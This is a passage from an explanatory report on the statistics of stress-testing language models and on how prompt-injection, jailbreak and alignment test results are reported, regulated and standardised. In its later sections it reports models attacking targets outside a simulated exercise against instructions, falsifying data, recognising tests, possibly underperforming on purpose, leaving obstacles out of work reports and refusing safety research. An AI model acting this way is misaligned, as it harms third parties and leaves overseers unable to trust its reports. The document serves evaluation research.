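| 400 | 5 | 5 | 10,000 | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 5,000 | 2.5 points |
| 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 50,000 | 1.8 points |

Running the same wordings ten times as often narrows the margin only from 5.54 to 5.51 points. Spreading the original 5,000 runs over 1,000 tasks would more than halve it.

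Extra runs do help another team check the result with the same tasks and wordings. The two teams' success rates should then differ only because of variation between runs, and by less than 0.9 points in 95% of cases. With one run per wording, the limit would be 2.0 points. If the second team's result is three points away, its setup is probably different. A team that writes its own 200 tasks in the same way could get a result up to 7.8 points away even if neither team made a mistake.

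### How much repetition helps in practice

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured these variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompt templates and five runs each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeating them revealed little. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Twelve of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

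Repetition could help more in other stress tests. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 where the provider allowed it, and most of their problems were either very easy or very hard for a given model. Results would vary more between runs at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty, so repetition would remove more variance.

New tasks also cost more than new runs. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

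best number of runs = √[(run variance / problem variance) × (cost of a problem / cost of a run)]

With their variance ratio of 0.28, five runs per problem is best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as one run. If a problem takes an hour to write and check and a run costs a few cents, repeated runs are worthwhile even though they add little precision.

Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per problem, then spending the rest of the budget on more problems. The pilot needs at least two runs because with only one, the tester can't tell a hard wording from an unlucky run. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how sensitive models are to changes in their prompts, has only one run for each item and wording, so it treats its estimate of the prompts' effect as an upper bound.

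### Wordings and judges that affect every task

The calculation for the airline assumes that each task has its own five rewordings. If the testers instead write every task in the same five styles, such as hurried or very formal, a style that the model handles badly will lower its score on all 200 tasks. Messing divides this shared variance only by the number of wordings. If 0.002 of the 0.04 is shared, it contributes 0.002/5, and the margin of error rises from 5.5 to 6.8 points. Testers can reduce this part of the error by adding styles, but not by adding tasks.

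The same is true of the judge. Messing examined 141 replies from a safety benchmark with a panel of three judges. Differences related to the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. On multiple-choice questions, which were scored with an answer key instead of a judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions. A tester therefore needs a pilot study to know where to spend the budget.

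In Messing's safety test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. For the safety test, he calculates that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

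Whether to use this larger error depends on the claim. If the airline will always use the same judge, variation between judges doesn't belong in the interval. Messing's simulations show that his method is too cautious in this case, since its 95% intervals contain the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

### Clustered standard errors

The most common mistake is to treat all 5,000 runs as independent. This gives a margin of 1.4 points, a quarter of the correct one. Clustered standard errors avoid the mistake without a separate estimate of each variance. Miller recommends them for tests with related questions, such as several about the same passage. If d is a score minus the overall average and n is the number of scores, then

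clustered standard error = (1/n) × √[(sum of d in cluster 1)² + (sum of d in cluster 2)² + …]

Suppose a model answers both questions about one passage correctly and both questions about another incorrectly. The average score is 0.5, the deviations from it sum to +1 for the first passage and −1 for the second, and the clustered standard error is √2/4, or about 0.35. Treating the four answers as independent gives 0.25. The clustered value is correct because the second question about each passage added no information, so the standard error should be the same as for two independent answers.

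In the airline test, each task is a cluster of 25 runs. When all clusters have the same size, the tester can average the runs for each task and analyze the 200 averages. The variance of these averages is 0.15 + 0.04/5 + 0.05/25 = 0.16, so the variance of their mean is again 0.16/200 = 0.0008. If several tasks depend on the same refund rule, their runs should form one cluster, because a model that misapplies the rule will fail all of those tasks.

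The difference can be large in real tests. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the unclustered one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test.

Miller's basic method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many scores follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the resulting error bars are usually far too small for small tests, and offers other methods. With 200 tasks, the normal distribution should be accurate enough for a success rate near 60%, but it fails near 0% or 100%. If a model attempts each of the 200 tasks once and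 completes them all, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero, but the exact Clopper-Pearson interval allows a failure rate of up to 1.8%.

### Comparing the same tasks

The airline's claim is about the loss from rewording, which is the difference between two success rates. The baseline has one wording and five runs for each task, so its squared standard error is (0.15 + 0.04)/200 + 0.05/1000 = 0.001. If the two success rates came from separate sets of tasks, the squared errors would add up to 0.0018, and the margin of error would be 8.3 points. The interval around the measured four-point loss would then run from a gain of 4.3 points to a loss of 12.3 points, so the test would be inconclusive.

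But both rates come from the same 200 tasks, so the testers can subtract one from the other for each task and average the differences. A task that is hard in every wording lowers both rates by the same amount, so its difficulty cancels out. If the difficulties cancelled exactly, the squared error would drop from 0.0018 to 0.0003.

In practice, rewording will hurt some tasks more than others. If the tasks' difficulties in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.9, a tenth of the task term remains:

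squared standard error = 0.0003 + 0.1 × (2 × 0.15/200) = 0.00045

The margin of error is then 4.2 points, and the interval runs from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 8.2. The whole interval lies below a ten-point loss, so the model passes. The interval also includes zero, so the test hasn't shown that rewording does any harm.

Miller notes that this gain in precision needs no extra runs. It also applies when comparing two models, since many of the same questions are usually hard for both. He recommends reporting the differences with their standard errors, because readers can't work out those errors from two separate averages without knowing the correlation between the scores.

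### How many tasks to plan for

A power calculation shows in advance whether a test is large enough. Miller's formula for a paired comparison, with the usual 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ, comes to

number of tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference per task) / δ²

For the airline, this variance is 0.00045 × 200 = 0.09. Detecting a three-point loss would take about 785 tasks, while 200 tasks are enough to detect a loss of 5.9 points. In Miller's example, the variance is 1/9, and detecting a three-point loss takes 969 questions.

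With 200 tasks, a model whose true loss is four points will meet the airline's pass mark about 81% of the time, and one whose true loss is ten points will meet it 2.5% of the time. If the airline finds 81% too low, it should add tasks before starting. It shouldn't add them after an inconclusive result unless the plan already allowed for that, because stopping as soon as the model passes makes a false pass more likely.

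The formula can also show when repetition is worthwhile. In another of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repetition helps much more here than in the airline's test because Miller assumes that most of the variation comes from the model's changing answers. The variances can come from a pilot or from earlier results, the approach named in the title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026).

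### Three seeds and the opposite ranking

The airline tests one finished model, but a claim about a training method needs several training runs with different seeds. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, for example, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared their method, BECON, with an older one called RepNoise. Both methods immunise a model, which means trying to make it hard to retrain for harmful purposes after release. The team retrained each immunised model on harmful examples for 20 epochs (passes through the data), then asked it 699 malicious questions and measured the share of replies that an automatic judge flagged as harmful.

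| | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.74% | 44.35% | 36.91% | 32.33% | 14.84 points |
| BECON | 27.47% | 24.61% | 24.57% | 25.55% | 1.66 points |

Lower scores are better. RepNoise leads by almost 12 points on the first seed, which is the only one in the paper's main results for this setting. BECON leads on the other two seeds and on average. Using more questions would not have prevented this reversal, because the standard error from sampling 699 questions is less than two points.

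Three seeds aren't enough to settle the ranking either, because the means differ by 6.8 points and the standard error of that difference is about 8.6. It is clearer that RepNoise's result depends heavily on the seed. At a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, RepNoise led by 24.7 points with the first seed, but the averages over three seeds were almost equal, at 32.68% and 33.43%.

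Nguyen and colleagues used extra seeds to rerun only two of the four settings in which RepNoise had led, and none in which BECON, their own method, had led. The reruns could therefore overturn only results that went against BECON. Choosing which settings to rerun before anyone saw the first results, or rerunning them all, would have been fairer.

### An adaptive round

The main test measures the average loss over rewordings that the testers wrote in advance. In an adaptive round, the testers look for worse rewordings. They read the failed conversations, pick 50 tasks at random, and try up to 20 new wordings on each to make the model fail. The two readers then check every wording that caused a failure.

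Some of these failures will happen by chance. If the model fails a task 5% of the time whatever the wording, 20 tries will produce at least one failure 64% of the time. So the testers also run the original wording 20 times on each of the 50 tasks, and they rerun each successful new wording several times. The useful result is how much more often the new wordings produce a failure than the same number of repeats of the original.

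The results of this round belong on a separate line, because it measures something different and is less precise. If the testers break 30 of the 50 tasks, the 95% interval for the share they could break is 45% to 74%. Publishing every attempt in order, including failed ones, lets another team start where the first one stopped.

### What to publish

Researchers should publish the tasks, rewordings, settings, analysis code and every model reply along with the scores. Another team can then apply a better judge to the replies years later, even if the company has withdrawn the model. Zhou and colleagues published their code and the result of every run, but not the programs the models wrote. Readers can therefore redo the statistics but can't check whether the tests accepted a faulty program.

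Some conferences ask authors to complete a checklist. The one in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) has questions about what kind of variation the error bars include, how the authors calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The last question matters here because the standard deviation between the airline's 200 task averages is 40 points, while the standard error of their mean is 2.8. Beyer and colleagues want conferences to write a checklist for each subfield, because researchers take general advice less seriously when parts of it don't apply to them. They also want reviewers to reject papers that ignore these checklists.

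Shared test programs can record many of the settings automatically. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, present one for agents that learn by trial and error, such as a simulated driver. It runs attacks and defences from a single command, saves the results in a standard format, and calculates the seed for each episode as

(experiment seed × 10,007 + episode number) mod 2³¹

Episode 5 of experiment 2 therefore always has the seed 20,019, and another team can rerun just that episode.

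A shared default can also lead many teams to run the same weak test. In RoAd-RL, the standard PGD attack starts from the unaltered input and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the allowed distance. It reaches the limit only if every step goes in the same direction, so after one wrong step it has too few left to get there. Teams that use this default may get similar results and still overestimate an agent's robustness.

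Many researchers write their own programs anyway. Beyer and colleagues blame inflexible and unreliable toolkits whose complexity can hide faults, and an academic system that gives little credit for maintaining software. For a single test like the airline's, a short program that another team can read in an hour may be easier to check than a large toolkit.

### What exact repetition leaves open

If the airline fixes every seed and uses a deterministic server, another team with the same setup can reproduce all 5,000 replies exactly. The second set adds no evidence about the model, because it repeats the same random draw. The success rate is still 60%, and the margin of error for new tasks is still 5.5 points. Repeating the tasks with new seeds would show how much the runs vary, but testing the claim about customers' requests in general requires new tasks.

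The result also applies only to the system the airline tested. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, its prompt or one of its tools changes. If a new refund rule changes the right answers, the old test would count correct replies as failures.

Publishing the tasks also creates a risk that developers will train later models on them, either deliberately or by collecting web text that includes them. Scores can then rise without any improvement on new requests. Nguyen and colleagues found that examples overlapped between the training, attack and evaluation sets of a widely used collection of harmful prompts, so they built separate sets. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new evaluation sets regularly, for example every three months.

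A developer can also submit many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Messing calculates that averaging over well-chosen prompts and judges reduces the room for this kind of gaming by about 43%.

The airline could keep another 100 tasks private and compare a model's scores on the two sets. A model that has trained on the public tasks should do better on them than on the private ones. But the sets contain different tasks, so one may be harder than the other, and the difference between the scores has a margin of error of 9.6 points. The comparison would reveal a model that had memorised most of the answers, but probably not one that had gained only three or four points from training on them. Outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes, so the airline should publish each private set when replacing it.

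## Stress tests in release decisions, standards and law

Developers use stress tests to help decide whether to release a model, and publish many of the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Laws and standards mostly require or describe such testing without setting a passing score.

### Prompt injection in system cards

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. An agent that follows them might send the user's private files to the attacker. Developers now often report resistance to prompt injection as an any-of-k rate, because an attacker can keep trying.

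OpenAI and Anthropic both use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's IPI (indirect prompt injection) Arena, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The security expert Schneier quotes Anthropic's results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

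| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not quoted | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not quoted | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not quoted | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not quoted | 8.5% | OpenAI |

Anthropic and OpenAI report rates for GPT-5.6 Sol that are seven points apart. They may have used different attacks, versions of Sol or safeguards. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. A direct comparison between Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5 and OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra is therefore unreliable.

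OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on but does not state whether Sol had them too, so some of the improvement from 27.0% to 8.5% could come from the safeguards rather than the model. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests with fixed jailbreak prompts, but not for either of these rates.

The 15 attempts are not independent. If every attempt on Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3.0% of the time, but the measured rate is 2.0%. The successes are probably concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios.

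OpenAI also ran an internal test, in which Astra resisted 99.79% of single attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell 18-fold, compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two tests count different things, but the gap may also exist because OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used the same attacker in the internal test. Image classifiers trained on one attack also looked more robust to that attack than to others.

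An outside team could not repeat the Gray Swan test from OpenAI's description, which gives the source of the attacks and the number of attempts but omits the attack texts, the sampling settings and the program around the model. Gray Swan could rerun its attacks on a later model, so its benchmark is more useful for tracking progress than a test that only OpenAI can run.

### Zero per cent or 78.6%

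An attack success rate means little without the task and the safeguards, because a developer could truthfully publish very different rates for the same model. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave separate results for these conditions, as VentureBeat reported. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

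The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, in which no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what users will encounter, the exact 95% confidence interval would include attack success rates of up to 2.8%. Attackers will also look for attacks that work, so real attacks are not a random sample either.

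A model that resists hidden instructions (prompt injection) may still comply with a user's own harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards it has in production, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than the other models compared.

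### Attacks that worked on the previous model

For its fixed jailbreak test, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to get past its GPT models, and Astra refused more of them than older models did. OpenAI acknowledges that this is expected because the prompts were designed to break earlier models. Choosing prompts this way exaggerates Astra's improvement. If a team collects 100 prompts that beat an old model, that model's score on them starts at zero, and a new model that is equally vulnerable to different prompts will look much better.

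OpenAI reduced a related problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. It also ran a test with attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation and are quite different from those used in training. In this test, Astra succeeds only if it avoids giving harmful help in all n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement than its score on the fixed prompts.

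### Unrequested attacks in simulation

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave the model a difficult simulated security exercise and measured how often the model attacked targets outside the exercise. This failure can happen without an outside attacker. AISI published the result on 28 September 2026.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. The conditions made the behaviour more likely than in ordinary use:

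- Earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident.
- AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity.
- When Astra asked for permission, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement.

Other language models simulated the result of every action, so Astra could not reach a real system. The 29.2% rate applies to this simulation and is not an estimate of how often the public version would attack anything.

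Help Net Security does not give the number of runs. If Astra and Sol had the same number, the smallest that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 completed attacks for Astra and three for Sol. The 95% interval for Astra's rate would then be 17% to 44%, compared with about 25% to 33% for 480 runs. Even with 48 runs each, so large a difference between the models would rarely arise by chance.

OpenAI's card does give counts from AISI's tests. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. These counts can't be the source of the 29.2%. AISI may have changed the set-up or counted a different outcome. The change in instructions lowered the rate 30-fold, so a second team that worded the scope differently could get a very different result.

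AISI also tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). It found no confirmed case of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in the research. These refusals give little evidence about what the models would do if they accepted the work.

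A mistake in the simulation can also make a test easier than intended. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that an error in the network's configuration let the models reach protected systems without completing an earlier stage. AISI disclosed the error and said that the network had no human defenders and the models had no safeguards. Another team that corrected the error might measure a lower success rate.

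Such tests are expensive to repeat. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI has released optstop, a program that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Stopping based on precision avoids the bias of stopping as soon as a model passes.

### When the model recognises the test

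Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it notices a test, the result may not carry over to ordinary use. Testers usually measure awareness by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, so they miss awareness the model doesn't write down.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reported reasoning setting and 41.1% at the second-highest, where GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7%. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs of one task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about Astra, because of this awareness and because testing lasted only three days.

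If a model expresses awareness of being tested in half of its runs and always behaves well in those, its failure rate in the other half is twice the measured average. Astra's 0.17% would then become 0.34%, which is still small. Unspoken awareness is a greater problem, because a model that recognised every test without saying so could have any failure rate in real use.

Awareness can also make a model behave worse, because it may attack a target it believes is simulated. In AISI's exercise, Astra often considered whether the target was simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of danger. According to OpenAI's card, however, models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

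OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model expressed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so expressed awareness doesn't explain Astra's advantage.

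The replay was imperfect. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real record from a pair, Sol chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; a rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### A shelved model and its successor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes required alignment tests that can block a model even from use inside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release.

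OpenAI cancelled a model's release because the model did not fully meet requirements for staying within its permitted scope or for how it told users about the work it had done, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. AFP reported her explanation, which appears in the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên's article *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. According to the article, the model also improved on earlier ones in some respects. OpenAI thus gave its internal test results more weight than these improvements, but Jain's quoted explanation includes no failure rate or pass mark.

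OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. According to the system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses.

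Jain had given two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, one of which was that it reported its work poorly. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been better at this than GPT-6.1 Astra, though it was worse than GPT-6 Astra. Alternatively, OpenAI may have applied a different standard. An outsider would need the failure rates of all three models and the limit OpenAI applied to tell which explanation is right.

thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. He also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some biology tests and did less well on them than it could have. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. Holding back could explain the disagreement, but so could a difference in the tests.

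### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently on all three throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and its security measures must address adversarial examples where appropriate.

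Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for robustness and does not define consistent performance. Developers must declare their accuracy metrics, and Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness for which they tested the system. One developer could therefore report accuracy under random noise while another reports it under a strong attack. Under Article 15, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually limit developers' choice of test conditions.

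These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, and must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The article does not specify which attacks to use, how many attempts to make or what success rate is acceptable. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice from 2025 to show that they comply. Companies that sign it commit to rigorous and reproducible evaluations but define their own levels of acceptable risk.

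### Standards without a pass mark

The EU plans to use harmonised standards to specify the details of Article 15. If a developer's system follows a harmonised standard that the EU has officially listed, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and their standard on accuracy and robustness was still a draft at the end of that year. The Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

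ISO/IEC 24029 is an international standard series on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessment. The second part, from 2023, sets out how to use formal methods, which include the verification programs used to certify image classifiers. A tester still has to choose the property to prove, the range of inputs and the result that counts as good enough.

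NIST AI 100-2 (2025) defines white-box and black-box attacks, classifies attacks and defences, and explains their limits. It gives testers a shared vocabulary but does not specify a test to run.

MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, comes closest to naming a single measure. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, from October 2025, reports a resilience gap, which is a model's ordinary safety score minus its score under jailbreak attacks. Suppose model A falls from 95% to 80% under attack and model B from 70% to 60%. Model B has the smaller gap but gives more unsafe replies in both tests, so the gap should be reported with both scores.

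| Document | Binding? | Metric for robustness | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from the postponed dates | Developer chooses | None, only an "appropriate level" |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | None, only a testing process | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | No | Several methods to choose from | None |
| NIST AI 100-2 | No | None, only terms and classes of attack | None |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | No | Resilience gap | None |

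### For and against fixed thresholds

Companies that compete to release models have a reason to interpret borderline results generously. A threshold set in advance would make that harder, because a developer couldn't decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the results. It would also let outsiders check a release decision, which they can't do for GPT-6.1 Astra.

The main argument against thresholds is that the measurements are not yet stable enough. Suppose a regulator banned agents that an attacker could mislead more than 25% of the time within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass on Anthropic's figure of 20.0% but fail on OpenAI's 27.0%. A developer could also meet the limit by training on the attacks in the test. Tests also go out of date. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

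The acceptable attack success rate also depends on how a model is used. An attack that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may be tolerable in an agent that summarises public web pages, but not in one that can transfer money. A single limit for all general-purpose models would be too strict for some uses or too loose for others.

Most of these objections apply to a percentage limit with no other conditions. A workable rule would also specify who runs the test, the attacks, the number of attempts and the safeguards, and it would apply the limit to the upper end of the confidence interval. A tester would need at least 368 independent scenarios without a single success to show, with an exact 95% interval, that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. The tester would also have to replace the attacks regularly and keep some of them private, which would make it harder for others to repeat the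 test exactly.

A rule that holds every company to the same numerical limit seems feasible for high-risk systems with a narrow purpose, because the regulator can describe the conditions of use. It is harder to justify for a general-purpose model that detects half of its tests as tests. A developer can still publish its own limits before testing and report the results against them, which would make its release decisions easier to check.
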